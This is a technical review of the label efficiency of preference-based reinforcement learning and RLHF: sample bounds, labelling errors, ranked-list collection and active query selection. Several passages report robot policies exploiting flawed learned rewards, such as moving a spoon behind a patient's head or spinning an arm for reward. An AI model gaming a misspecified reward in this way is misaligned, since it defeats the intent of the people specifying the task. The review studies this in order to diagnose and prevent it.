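*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) presents a complete learning method that uses such comparisons without a reward model. The algorithm works backwards from the last step of the task, comparing actions in each situation until one is reliably preferred. The number of episodes it needs scales with one over the square of the smallest gap between a win probability and one half, the same scaling as for the majority vote.

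They also show how a majority vote can fail. Suppose one action earns a reward of 10 a tenth of the time and 0.9 otherwise, while another always earns 1. The first action earns 1.81 on average but loses 90% of single comparisons, so adding votes makes the majority more likely to pick the wrong action. Zhang and colleagues solve this by having the labeller compare the average quality of two large batches of trajectories. The batches must be larger when the rewards vary more or the averages are closer together. Larger batches mean more work per query, so the number of queries understates the labeller's work.

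### The cost of random mistakes

Suppose a labeller gives the opposite of the intended answer at random with probability e. A policy that would have won with probability p now wins with probability p′, where

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)(p-\tfrac{1}{2})$$

Randomly flipping a fraction e of the answers shrinks the winner's lead by a factor of 1 − 2e. Because the number of comparisons needed grows with one over the square of the lead, near-even pairs need about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. This is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%, while at 50% the answers contain no information.

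For the policy that wins 60% of the time, a flip rate of 10% raises the number of comparisons needed from 65 to about 100. At a 70% win rate, the number rises from 14 to 24, a somewhat larger proportional increase but a much smaller total.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. Half of those would be right by luck, so the flip rate is 5%, which requires about 1.2 times as many labels as error-free answers would. Where human answers on their robot tasks were only half as useful as simulated ones, a random flip rate of about 15% would be enough to explain the difference.

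These factors apply only to mistakes that are independent of each other. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, use two numbers to describe a labeller. The first, β, measures how consistently the labeller follows their own view of the reward, and the second, λ, measures how close that view is to the true reward. A low β produces scattered mistakes that average out, but a low λ can make the labeller repeat the same mistake, for example by always undervaluing saving energy.

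In tests on two small control problems, the final policy improved with a higher β, a higher λ or a larger set of comparisons collected beforehand. A larger set helped even when the labeller was mediocre. The researchers also prove a bound on the policy's shortfall that falls at a rate of 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons made during training. The bound shrinks towards zero even if the labeller has a mistaken view of the reward. That seems too optimistic when the same person answers every question.

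### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

In reinforcement learning, the agent has to discover good behaviour before anyone can compare it, which may take millions of steps. If it needed a label for every episode, the number of comparisons would grow with the difficulty of exploration. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that this isn't necessary. Their method places a program between the labeller and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm:

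1. The program keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far.
2. When the learning algorithm asks for the reward of a trajectory, the program checks whether the functions in the set roughly agree on it.
3. If they agree, the program returns that reward without asking the labeller.
4. If they disagree, the labeller repeatedly compares the trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory. The program converts the share of wins into a reward and discards the functions that no longer fit.

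The agent needs no more experience than it would if the reward were known. The number of comparisons depends on how complex the reward is and how precisely the agent must learn it, but not on how long the agent explores. As the set of plausible rewards shrinks, the program requests fewer comparisons, and eventually none.

The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that the program knows the formula linking reward gaps to answers. It also assumes that answers become measurably more one-sided as the gap grows. A labeller who always picks the option with the higher reward violates this condition, and Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can then be impossible to identify. Such a labeller reveals the order of the rewards but not the distances between them, and the choice between a gamble and a safe option depends on those distances. Perfect simulated teachers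 avoid much of this problem in practice because they compare total rewards over many steps, so their answers show, for instance, whether one very good step outweighs three poor ones.

As a forecast, the bound is far too high. For a problem with a finite list of states and actions, where the labeller compares single actions, the number of comparisons grows as

$$\frac{(\text{steps} \times \text{states} \times \text{actions})^2}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}$$

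Here ε is the shortfall the user will accept, and α is the lowest slope of the curve that links reward gaps to answers. A tiny world might have ten states, four actions and episodes of ten steps, with each step earning at most 1. To come within 10% of the maximum return in that world, the formula gives about four million comparisons, even without its constant and logarithmic factors. The world has only 40 state-action combinations, so that many comparisons could cover each of the 780 possible pairs of combinations more than 5,000 times. The robots in the earlier experiments learned much harder tasks from a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons.

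Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, use random samples in place of the set of plausible rewards, which can be very hard to compute. Their algorithm draws pairs of reward models from a distribution around its current estimate and measures how much, on average, the two models differ in the reward gap they predict between two trajectories. It queries the labeller only if this average difference exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold leads to more queries and better policies during training, and Wu and Sun prove that this trade-off is close to the best possible. Their proof for this algorithm assumes that the rewards and the environment's dynamics are linear in known features.

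The algorithm always compares a trajectory from the latest policy with one from an earlier policy. This avoids a further source of diminishing returns in methods like that of Christiano and colleagues. Two trajectories from the same policy become more alike as the policy settles on one way of behaving, so comparing them reveals less and less.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) adds a way to choose which pairs to ask about. The method trains each policy on a reward drawn at random from around the current estimate, so the agent explores behaviour that several plausible rewards would favour. It saves the resulting pairs of trajectories until they could add a set amount of information. It then picks the pairs that add the most, and stops once the chosen pairs provide as much information as asking about every pair would have. Several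 people can label the chosen pairs at the same time.

The method measures information as the logarithm of a determinant, which has diminishing returns. With a single feature, the determinant is a running total. If it starts at 1 and each comparison adds 1, the first comparison raises the logarithm by 0.69, the second by 0.41, the third by 0.29 and the hundredth by 0.01. With several features, a comparison adds more if it varies a feature that earlier comparisons neglected, so the method keeps shifting toward the features covered least.

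For a simpler version without this selection step, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons grows as d³/ε², again with a factor for the slope of the answer curve. Halving the acceptable shortfall ε therefore quadruples the number of comparisons, as the square-root rule implies. The proof assumes a linear reward and a learning algorithm that can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward it receives.

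They also cite a worst-case result that keeping the total shortfall over a training run low requires the number of queries to grow in proportion to the number of training rounds. Selecting queries did much better than that in their own experiment, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with simulated labels and ten runs per method. All versions performed about as well as training on the true reward, and the version that selected its queries achieved the highest reward with far fewer of them. Pole balancing is one of the easiest control tasks, so this doesn't show how many queries selection would save on harder ones.

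### Large differences in reward

Most of these bounds get much worse as the range of possible rewards grows. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the worse of two options wins about once in 150 comparisons if the reward gap is 5, and about once in 22,000 if it is 10. To tell a gap of 10 from a gap of 11, the learner has to see some of these rare upsets, so the number of comparisons it needs grows exponentially with the gap. The bound of Zhu and colleagues accounts for this effect through γ. Raising the largest possible reward from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons their guarantee requires by about 870.

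Large gaps can often be measured with far fewer comparisons by using intermediate options. If two options differ by 10 and intermediate options divide that gap into ten steps of 1, measuring each step and adding up the results takes about 1/43 as many comparisons as measuring the whole gap directly to the same precision. A learner that only needs a good policy can often skip measuring large gaps, since it rarely matters exactly how bad a clearly inferior option is.

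Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, prove that the number of comparisons needed does not have to grow exponentially with the reward range when a language model collects comparisons during training. They state that all earlier algorithms for this setting had exponential growth and that theirs is the first to make the growth polynomial. It also outperformed the methods they compared it with in experiments using the same amount of data. The difference should matter most for questions with objectively correct answers, where labellers nearly always agree on the better response. For robot tasks where typical reward gaps are small, the exponential factor mainly reflects extreme cases that the proofs must cover.

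### How many comparisons determine the whole reward?

Drago and colleagues calculate the minimum number of queries needed to find a compatible reward in problems with a finite list of states and actions, where each step of an episode can have its own reward function. With a labeller who never errs, the task amounts to sorting all the combinations of state and action at each step. If the learner must choose its questions in advance, it may need to ask about every pair, which takes 7,800 queries in the tiny world above, with 40 combinations and ten steps. If it can choose each question after seeing the previous answers, it can skip comparing A with C once it knows that A beats B and B beats C. The minimum then grows like the number of comparisons in an efficient sorting algorithm, which gives roughly 2,100 queries for the same world.

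In the worst case, leaving out one necessary query can make the error in the recovered reward as large as the whole reward range. Returns don't diminish in that case, since the last comparison may matter as much as all the others. But in real experiments policies improve gradually, because most of the missing queries concern options that a good policy would never choose.

With a Bradley-Terry labeller, the best strategy is to arrange the options from worst to best and compare each with its neighbour. Near-even pairs are the most useful because their win rates change fastest with the reward gap. The bound that Drago and colleagues prove depends on the most lopsided pair in the chain. If the labeller gives the same answer to that pair 95% of the time, the bound is about 28 times higher than if every pair were even. The researchers suggest that favouring near-even pairs may be a limitation of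 the model, since one might expect clear-cut answers to be more informative. Real people may also find very similar clips hard to judge at all, which the model doesn't capture.

The theory assumes that the software can construct any trajectory for a comparison, even one the agent could not produce. In simulations with three states, three actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Drago and colleagues varied how much error in the reward they would accept. Even when they allowed the most error, the resulting policy earned 3.572 on average, compared with 3.576 for the best possible policy. The number of comparisons, set by the worst-case formula, was so large that the actual error was far smaller than the allowed error.

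## Why do some methods stop improving well below the true-reward result?

Diminishing returns explain why a curve flattens as it nears the true-reward result, but not why some curves flatten far below it. Comparisons can still contain useful information when a curve flattens at that level. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduces LiRE, a method that got past several such plateaus without adding any labels. LiRE changes how the software chooses comparisons and how the reward model learns from them.

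### Plateaus in eight robot-arm tasks

Choi and colleagues worked offline, so the agent learned only from a fixed set of recordings. For each of eight Meta-World tasks, they trained agents on the true reward until the agents succeeded roughly half the time, and kept recordings of all the experience up to that point. A simulated teacher then compared 25-step clips from these recordings. It made no mistakes, but it called a tie if the clips' total true rewards differed by less than 12.5 points out of a possible 250. The researchers fitted a reward model to the answers, used it to score every recorded step, and trained a policy on the scored recordings with implicit Q-learning, a common offline algorithm.

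The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over six runs. The standard method compares random pairs of clips and uses the Bradley-Terry model.

| Task | Standard, 500 labels | Standard, 1,000 | LiRE, 500 | LiRE, 1,000 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button from above | 10 | 9 | 67 | 83 | 88 |
| Press button behind wall | 0 | 1 | 79 | 81 | 56 |
| Close box | 10 | 17 | 52 | 89 | 93 |
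| Turn dial | 50 | 59 | 79 | 77 | 75 |
| Pull lever | 51 | 51 | 96 | 99 | 98 |
| Sweep | 80 | 91 | 78 | 76 | 98 |
| Sweep into hole | 25 | 26 | 49 | 58 | 79 |
| Open drawer | 98 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

Doubling the labels did not improve the standard method on the first button task or the lever task. On the first button task, a policy trained with a reward of zero at every step succeeded 12% of the time, so the standard learned reward was no better than having no reward. On three tasks (closing the box, sweeping into the hole and pressing the button behind the wall), the standard method's success rate stayed below 50% even with 2,000 labels.

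LiRE did much better on most tasks. With 200 labels, it beat the standard method with 1,000 labels on every task except sweeping. But LiRE can also plateau. On a second set of recordings, which mixed expert and random behaviour, doubling the labels raised its success at closing the box only from 25% to 28%, compared with 65% for the true reward.

### Building ranked lists

LiRE collects its comparisons by sorting clips into a list, from worst to best:

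1. The software draws a random clip and puts it in an empty list.
2. It draws a new clip, and the labeller compares it with a clip in the middle of the list.
3. If the new clip is better, the search continues in the upper half of the list. If it is worse, the search continues in the lower half. If the two are equal, the new clip joins the other clip's group.
4. Once the new clip has a place, the software draws another. After 100 comparisons, it starts a new list.
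5. The software derives an answer for every pair of clips in the same list, and the reward model trains on all of these pairs.

This procedure is called binary insertion. If a list has seven groups, three answers are enough to place a new clip, and its position then shows how it ranks against every other clip in the list. On average, 100 answers placed about 47 clips in nine groups and produced about 1,100 training pairs. With independent pairs, 100 answers cover 200 clips but produce only 100 training pairs.

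The derived pairs also put the clips on a common scale. If the reward model scores clip B one point above A, and C one point above B, then C must be two points above A. An isolated pair shows only that one clip beats another, not how either compares with the rest. Longer lists generally worked better. With 500 labels and LiRE's scoring formula, the success rate at pressing the button from above was 37% with independent pairs, 67% with five lists and 78% with a single list.

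The main practical drawback is that each question depends on the previous answer, so several people can't work on the same list at once. The method also assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if C beats B and B beats A, then C beats A. Random errors break this assumption, but LiRE tolerated them fairly well. When both methods used LiRE's scoring formula on the lever task, LiRE did better with 30% of answers flipped than independent pairs did with no errors.

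### Changing the scoring formula

LiRE also replaces the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry model with the summed rewards themselves:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{R_A}{R_A + R_B}$$

The reward of each step must now be positive, and Choi and colleagues keep it between 0 and 2. They call this a linear score function. It can make the same predictions as the Bradley-Terry model, but with different rewards. For example, if four clips have summed rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 under the Bradley-Terry model, their summed rewards under the linear score function must be in the ratio 1 : 2.7 : 7.4 : 20.1 to give the same probabilities.

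The difference matters when a policy trains on these rewards. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the Bradley-Terry rewards are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, while the linear ones are 0, 0.09, 0.33 and 1. An arm that hovers near the button without pressing it might earn two-thirds of the maximum under the Bradley-Terry rewards but only one-third under the linear ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that their linear reward model separates the best behaviour from the good more clearly, which would explain the better policies.

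### Which change mattered?

Choi and colleagues tested the lists and the linear formula separately with 500 labels. They also trained some of the reward models for longer. The table shows success rates averaged over the eight tasks.

| Comparisons | Formula | 300 passes over the data | 5,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | Bradley-Terry | 40% | 57% |
| Ranked lists | Bradley-Terry | 46% | 75% |
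| Independent pairs | Linear | 54% | Not reported |
| Ranked lists | Linear | 75% | 81% |

After 300 passes, the number used for the main results, the lists alone added 5 percentage points and the linear formula alone added 13, but together they added 34. The difference was largest for the button behind the wall, where success was 0% with neither change, 1% with lists, 8% with the linear formula and 79% with both.

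With the same labels, training the reward model for longer raised the standard method from 10% to 33% at pressing the button from above and from 51% to 76% at pulling the lever. So part of the plateau came from a reward model that had not finished learning from the first 500 labels. The reward model trained on batches of 512 comparisons, so each pass over 500 labels was a single update, and 300 passes gave it only 300 updates. If a pass covers all the derived pairs, LiRE's reward model received more than 3,000 updates.

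Extra updates don't explain all of LiRE's lead, since the standard method still averaged only 57% after 5,000 passes. But with longer training, lists with the ordinary formula scored only 6 points below the full method, and most of that gap came from the button behind the wall. Even that gap is uncertain, because the paper reports exactly the same average and spread for both button tasks, which may be a copying error. The linear formula seems to have helped mainly by compensating for short training, while the lists still helped when training was longer.

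A small test with human labels supports the same conclusion. One of the researchers gave 200 answers for each way of collecting comparisons, using new recordings of the first button task. The success rate was 38% with the standard method, 43% with the linear formula alone, 78% with lists alone and 91% with both.

### Later tests of the plateau and of LiRE

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, reran the standard method on the same recordings. On the task of pressing a button from above, they found the same plateau, with 10% success at 500 labels and 8% at 1,000. But on the lever task, success rose from 79% to 89%, whereas Choi and colleagues had found 51% at both label counts. The lever plateau therefore seems to depend on implementation details.

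Kang and Oh then kept the standard reward model and changed only how the policy learns from it. Their method, APPO, gives low value estimates to actions that the policy favours over the recorded ones. It also uses the reward model only to predict the difference in total reward between two clips, which is what comparisons measure. On the task of pressing the button from above, APPO reached 54% success with 500 labels and 59% with 1,000. The learned reward was therefore much more useful than the 10% result suggested. However, APPO did far worse at sweeping, with 17% success at 1,000 labels compared with 88% for the standard method.

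LiRE's advantage also varies with the task and the data. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with OPRL, which selects pairs on which several reward models disagree. With 2,000 comparisons, LiRE had a higher average return on tasks with a simulated cheetah (313 against 276), but a lower one with a four-legged robot (379 against 631). LiRE also did badly on two tasks with a robot hand turning a pen, scoring 4.5 and 14.4 while the other methods scored between 70 and 89. The human answers for these tasks already existed, so LiRE could not choose the next comparison, and it had few repeated clips from which to build lists.

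Yang and colleagues' own method first uses unlabelled recordings to learn where different behaviours lead, then uses comparisons to find the behaviour the labeller wants. On the four-legged robot, cutting the budget from 2,000 comparisons to 200 lowered its performance by only about 10%, and it still beat OPRL. A shortage of labels can't have held the older methods back on those tasks.

### Labelling errors

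The B-Pref benchmark of Lee and colleagues has six simulated teachers, five of which imitate ways in which people depart from perfect answers.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks the clip with the higher true total |
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, so it errs mostly on close calls |
| Mistaken | Gives the perfect teacher's answer but reverses it 10% of the time |
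| Skipping | Declines to answer if both clips score below a threshold |
| Tying | Calls the clips equal if their totals differ by less than a threshold |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step only 0.9 times the weight of the next one |

The thresholds are a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over a clip, so they rise as the agent improves.

Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method with each teacher, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Policies often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken teachers. On the four-legged walking task, policies did better with the skipping and tying teachers than with the perfect one, perhaps because forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips exaggerates a trivial difference. Label smoothing, which STAR uses to treat each answer as slightly uncertain, barely improved PEBBLE's results with the mistaken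 teacher.

Because these results come from fixed budgets, they don't show whether errors only slow learning or also cause a plateau. Random errors mainly raise the number of labels needed, but they can also distort the learned reward permanently. If the better clip wins only 90% of the time no matter how much better it is, the reward gap that best fits a single pair is 2.2, the same as in STAR with ε = 0.1. Collecting more labels doesn't correct this estimate, even when the true gap is 5 or 10. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by including an error rate in the formula.

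The short-sighted teacher's errors are systematic. In the walking tasks, which use 50-step clips, it puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps. It may therefore prefer a clip in which the robot lies still and then gets up to one in which the robot walks well and then stumbles. With more answers from this teacher, the reward model would learn the teacher's bias more precisely. People may have similar biases, and asking the same person again would not reveal them.

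### Preferences that the reward model can't represent

Even perfect labels are of limited use if the reward model cannot observe what they depend on. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. In one experiment, the reward model had no information about what happened to the food. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had the full information. A policy trained on the true reward reached 99% even though it could not observe the food, so the missing information mattered only for learning the reward.

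The standard reward model also scores each step separately, so it can't represent a preference that depends on the order of events unless its inputs include some memory of earlier steps. Choi and colleagues tested Preference Transformer, whose reward model reads the whole sequence of steps. With 500 labels, it raised success from 51% to 82% on the lever task but lowered it from 80% to 43% on the sweeping task. A more flexible model can represent more preferences, but it can also fit a small set of labels in more wrong ways.

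Some preferences don't fit any single reward function. Suppose a labeller prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, because a different quality stands out in each pair. However many labels are collected, any ranking gets at least one of the three pairs wrong, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A, B and C the same reward.

Having the right inputs may not be enough either. Tien and colleagues also studied a robot that scratches an itch on a person's arm. A successful scratch depends on the tool's current and previous positions and the force it applies. The reward model received all of these inputs but failed to learn how to combine them, even with a larger network and more data. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched successfully.

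### Features that predict preferences for the wrong reason

A reward model can predict preferences accurately by relying on something that merely accompanies good behaviour. Researchers call this causal confusion. Tien and colleagues trained reward models on datasets of three sizes, all with error-free simulated labels. The table shows how often the resulting policies succeeded, averaged over three runs.

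| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 | 52,326 | True reward | Held-out accuracy with 52,326 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% | 97% |
| Feed a patient | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% | 98% |
| Scratch an itch | 0% | 0% | 1% | 97% | 93% |

In most of the feeding recordings, the spoon approached from in front of the face. The reward model learned to give higher rewards for a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, which becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth. This worked almost as well as the true distance on the recordings, but it gave an even higher reward for moving the spoon behind the patient's head, so the policy learned to do that.

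On the reaching task, recordings with fast arm movement happened to have slightly higher rewards. The learned reward therefore rose with speed, and the policy folded the arm and spun it much faster than in any recording. Researchers call a similar effect in language models over-optimisation. Performance on the reaching task improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, from the reward model.

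Reward models trained with a teacher that made errors or skipped pairs had held-out accuracy at least as high as those trained with a perfect teacher, but led to far worse policies. In B-Pref, by contrast, skipping sometimes helped. This may be because the B-Pref agents kept producing new clips, whereas here the dataset was fixed and skipping pairs removed evidence about bad behaviour.

The largest dataset has 52,326 comparisons, but these are all the possible pairs from only 324 recordings, which an efficient sorting method could rank with about 2,400 comparisons. From the smallest dataset to the largest, the number of comparisons grew 67-fold but the number of recordings only eightfold. The experiment therefore shows that more comparisons of similar behaviour may not help, but provides less evidence about the effect of using thousands of varied recordings.

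More data can sometimes remove the confusion. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid-world tasks with misleading clues in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. Agents in the recordings usually stop at the goal, so a reward model may learn to give high reward to still water. The policy can then earn reward by standing still anywhere.

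Their method builds a ranked list, much as LiRE does, but picks the clips whose position in the list would be most informative for the reward model. It failed in 2 of 25 runs, while the standard method failed in 6 of 25, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard method still failed in some runs with 900 comparisons, and needed 1,500 to become as consistent as the list method was with 300. It was improving slowly, but would have appeared stuck if tested only over a narrow range of budgets.

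Another approach is to ask labellers for their reasons as well as their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tests this on Meta-World with 100 comparisons per task.

### Recordings that never show what matters

Labels can only distinguish between reward functions that predict different preferences over the recorded behaviour. The labeller could easily have corrected the feeding robot's mistake if the clips had shown the spoon behind the patient's head.

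Kang and Oh prove a guarantee that, like that of Zhu and colleagues, depends on a coverage factor. Kang and Oh define this factor as the largest ratio between how often the best policy produces a trajectory and how often the recordings contain it. If the recordings lack any trajectory that the best policy produces, the factor is infinite and the guarantee fails, however many comparisons are collected.

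Yang and colleagues tested their method on a task in which a simulated point must move to one of four corners. It scored between 598 and 927 for three corners but only 6 for the bottom right, which rarely appears in the recordings. The best method that received the true reward scored only 236 there, whereas the best score for each of the other corners was above 750, so better labels alone could not have closed the gap between the bottom right and the other corners.

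Collecting new behaviour during training doesn't always solve this problem. Tien and colleagues repeatedly added ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled them and continued training, but the policies were still poor after 50 rounds. New comparisons may also concern behaviour that the current policy no longer produces, a problem known as query-policy misalignment.

### How to diagnose a plateau

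A useful first check is to train one policy on the true reward and another on a reward of zero, using the same behaviour data and algorithm as for the learned reward. If the true-reward policy also does badly, the problem is in the data or the policy training. If the learned-reward policy does no better than the zero-reward one, the learned reward in its current form is not improving the policy.

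If the true-reward policy does well, the next step is to run both policies and compare the total *learned* reward each one earns, a test that Tien and colleagues used. If the worse policy earns more, the learned reward is wrong, however high its held-out accuracy. On the reaching task with the largest dataset, the spinning arm earned 45 points of learned reward and the successful policy only 3. If the better policy earns more, policy training has failed to find behaviour that scores higher under the learned reward. On a running task with a simulated cheetah, for example, the true-reward policy earned 816 points of learned reward, while the policy trained on the learned reward earned only 191.

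The experimenter can then change one part of the method at a time, starting with changes that need no new labels.

| Change | If performance rises | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Train the reward model for longer on the same labels | It had not finished learning from them | Short training is not the main limit |
| Change the reward model's inputs, size or formula | The old model could not represent the preference or relied on a misleading feature | These choices are probably not the limit, or the data can't separate the explanations |
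| Keep the reward model but change the policy training | The learned reward was better than the policy suggested | The reward or the behaviour data is more likely at fault |
| Replace the answers with those of a perfect simulated teacher | Labelling errors were the limit | Better labels of the same pairs won't help |
| Collect four times as many labels on the same recordings | The curve was rising slowly and had not reached a plateau | Something other than the number of labels is the limit |
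| Record new behaviour but keep the number of labels fixed | The old recordings lacked important behaviour | The new recordings lack it too, or the problem lies elsewhere |

Without a true reward, experimenters can't use a perfect teacher. They can instead ask the same person to compare the same pairs twice, which reveals random errors, and then ask other people, which may reveal systematic errors.

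Pressing a button from above is a task that shows how several causes can combine. Training with the true reward reached 88% success, so the recordings were good enough, and the simulated labels contained no errors. Doubling the number of labels had no effect. Training the reward model for longer raised success from 10% to 33%, and adding ranked lists raised it to 68%. In separate experiments by Kang and Oh, changing the policy training raised it from 10% to 54%. The reward model and the policy training had therefore both failed to use some of the information in the labels.

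Changing one part at a time can also miss a cause. For the button behind the wall, ranked lists and the linear formula raised success by only 1 and 8 percentage points when used separately, but together they raised it to 79%. An experimenter who tried them only separately might have dropped both. Changes that look weak alone are therefore worth testing in combination before anyone pays for more labels.

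## Does choosing which pairs to ask about reduce the number needed?

Most pairs of stored clips would do little to improve a reward model, either because the model can already predict the answer or because the clips show behaviour that no longer matters to the policy. Active selection aims to use the query budget on the remaining pairs. Typically, the software draws a large set of candidate pairs at random, scores each one, sends the highest-scoring pairs to the labeller and retrains the reward model before the next round. The baseline is to send random pairs instead.

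Choosing which pairs to ask about has clearly beaten that baseline in some experiments and made no difference in others. The result depends mainly on what the score measures and where the candidate pairs come from.

### Scoring pairs by uncertainty

The most common score is ensemble disagreement. Several reward models train on the same answers from different random starting points, and each predicts which clip the labeller will prefer. If a share p of the models favours clip A, the variance of their votes is

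$$p(1-p)$$

This is zero when all the models agree and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly.

Suppose ten models split 5 to 5 on one pair and 9 to 1 on another. The pairs score 0.25 and 0.09, so the software selects the evenly split pair. If the labeller never errs and each model is equally likely to be the right one, the answer rules out five models. An answer on the other pair would rule out 1.8 models on average, because it would rule out one model nine times out of ten and nine models one time in ten.

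Counting votes ignores how confident the models are. Suppose five models give clip A a 51% chance of winning and the other five give it 49%. The vote is still 5 to 5, but all ten models rate the clips as almost equally good. The labeller's answer will be close to a coin toss whichever model is right, so it can't show which model to keep.

Expected information gain separates these two kinds of uncertainty. Let $p_i$ be the probability that model i gives to clip A, $\bar p$ the average over all M models, and H the entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is:

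$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$$\text{information gain} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i)$$

The subtracted term is the unpredictability that would remain even if the learner knew which model was right. A simpler rule, entropy selection, uses only $H(\bar p)$.

| Pair | Probabilities from the ten models | Variance of votes | Entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
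| Even split, confident models | Five 0.9, five 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.00 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 9-to-1 split, confident models | Nine 0.9, one 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.68 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Even split, near tie | Five 0.51, five 0.49 | 0.25 | 1.00 bits | 0.0003 bits |

Entropy and the variance of the votes both rank the near tie as high as the best pair. Its information gain, however, is about 700 times smaller than that of the 9-to-1 pair. Lee and colleagues, in B-Pref, use the variance of the probabilities instead of the votes, which also gives the near tie a very low score.

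This may seem to contradict the result of Drago and colleagues that near-even pairs are the most useful under the Bradley-Terry model. The two fit together if the models' predictions lie fairly close to each other, because the information gain in bits is then approximately

$$0.72 \times \bar p(1-\bar p) \times \sigma^2$$

where σ² is the variance of the reward gaps that the models predict. The middle factor favours near-even pairs. But if every model already predicts a gap of about zero, σ² is tiny and the answer adds almost nothing. The most useful pairs are those that could turn out to be close or not.

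### Scoring pairs by variety

Coverage rules ignore the reward model's predictions and choose pairs that differ from each other. Lee and colleagues join the states of both clips into one long list of numbers, x, and choose a set of pairs S that keeps the following distance small:

$$\max_{x}\ \min_{s \in S}\ \lVert x - s \rVert$$

This is the distance from the most isolated candidate to its nearest chosen pair. The rule avoids near-duplicate questions, but it may also use labels on unusual behaviour that is irrelevant to the task.

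Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, measures variety by its effect on the estimated reward. Take the linear reward from earlier, a weighted sum of features, and let z be the difference in features between the two clips of a pair. The comparisons made so far determine a matrix Λ, and the uncertainty about a new pair's reward gap is proportional to its width:

$$\Lambda = \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\, z_s z_s^{\top}, \qquad \text{width}(z) = \sqrt{z^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}z}$$

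If earlier pairs differed in speed but rarely in height, a pair that differs in height has a large width. A G-optimal design minimises the largest width over all pairs. A D-optimal design shrinks the whole region of plausible weights by maximising the determinant of Λ. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues used the logarithm of this determinant as their measure of information. When the software picks one pair at a time, the D-optimal choice is the pair with the largest p(1−p) × width². The approximation above contains the same product, so D-optimal design and information gain often favour similar pairs.

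### Evidence in favour of selection

Lee and colleagues compared six selection rules on the four-legged walking task. They trained PEBBLE with 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons, using ten runs per rule. Disagreement and entropy led to better policies than random selection. Coverage did no better than random selection and took longer to compute. Adding coverage to disagreement or entropy did not improve on using either alone.

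They also checked how often each rule picked near-tied pairs, using the simulated teacher that calls two clips equal when their rewards are close. The uncertainty rules produced more ties than the others but still gave higher returns. Uncertainty selection might look worse with a teacher who must always choose a side, because a forced choice between near-equal clips can mislead the reward model.

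These results are for the true return of the finished policy, which is the right measure, but they come from a single task. Hu, Li and colleagues, whose own method is described below, note that complex selection rules have often beaten random selection only slightly.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that design rules based on width overlook something simple. Suppose the estimated reward gap for one pair is 5, give or take 2, and for another it is 0.3, give or take 0.6. The first estimate is less precise, but the learner already knows which option is better. For the second pair it does not. Their greedy rule therefore scores a pair by

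$$\text{width of the uncertainty} - |\text{estimated gap}|$$

which gives −3 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

They prove that this can save many labels. In their example, each of d pairs depends on its own feature, and all the reward gaps are 1 except for one small gap, ε. A width-based rule needs about d/ε² comparisons to get the direction of every preference right, while theirs needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 comparisons versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

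However, nearly all of this saving comes from the one near tie. The width-based rule settles the other 99 pairs after roughly 100 comparisons, and a mistake on the last pair would reduce reward by only 0.1. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should rank every pair correctly, not just pick a winner. Someone who only needs a good policy could often leave the near tie unresolved.

The main experiment used a public dataset from Anthropic in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot responses. It trained only a linear reward on text features from a small language model, Gemma 2, and requested labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved little, while choosing pairs with the smallest estimated gap started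 slowly and caught up later. The greedy score combines elements of both rules, which may explain why it did well throughout.

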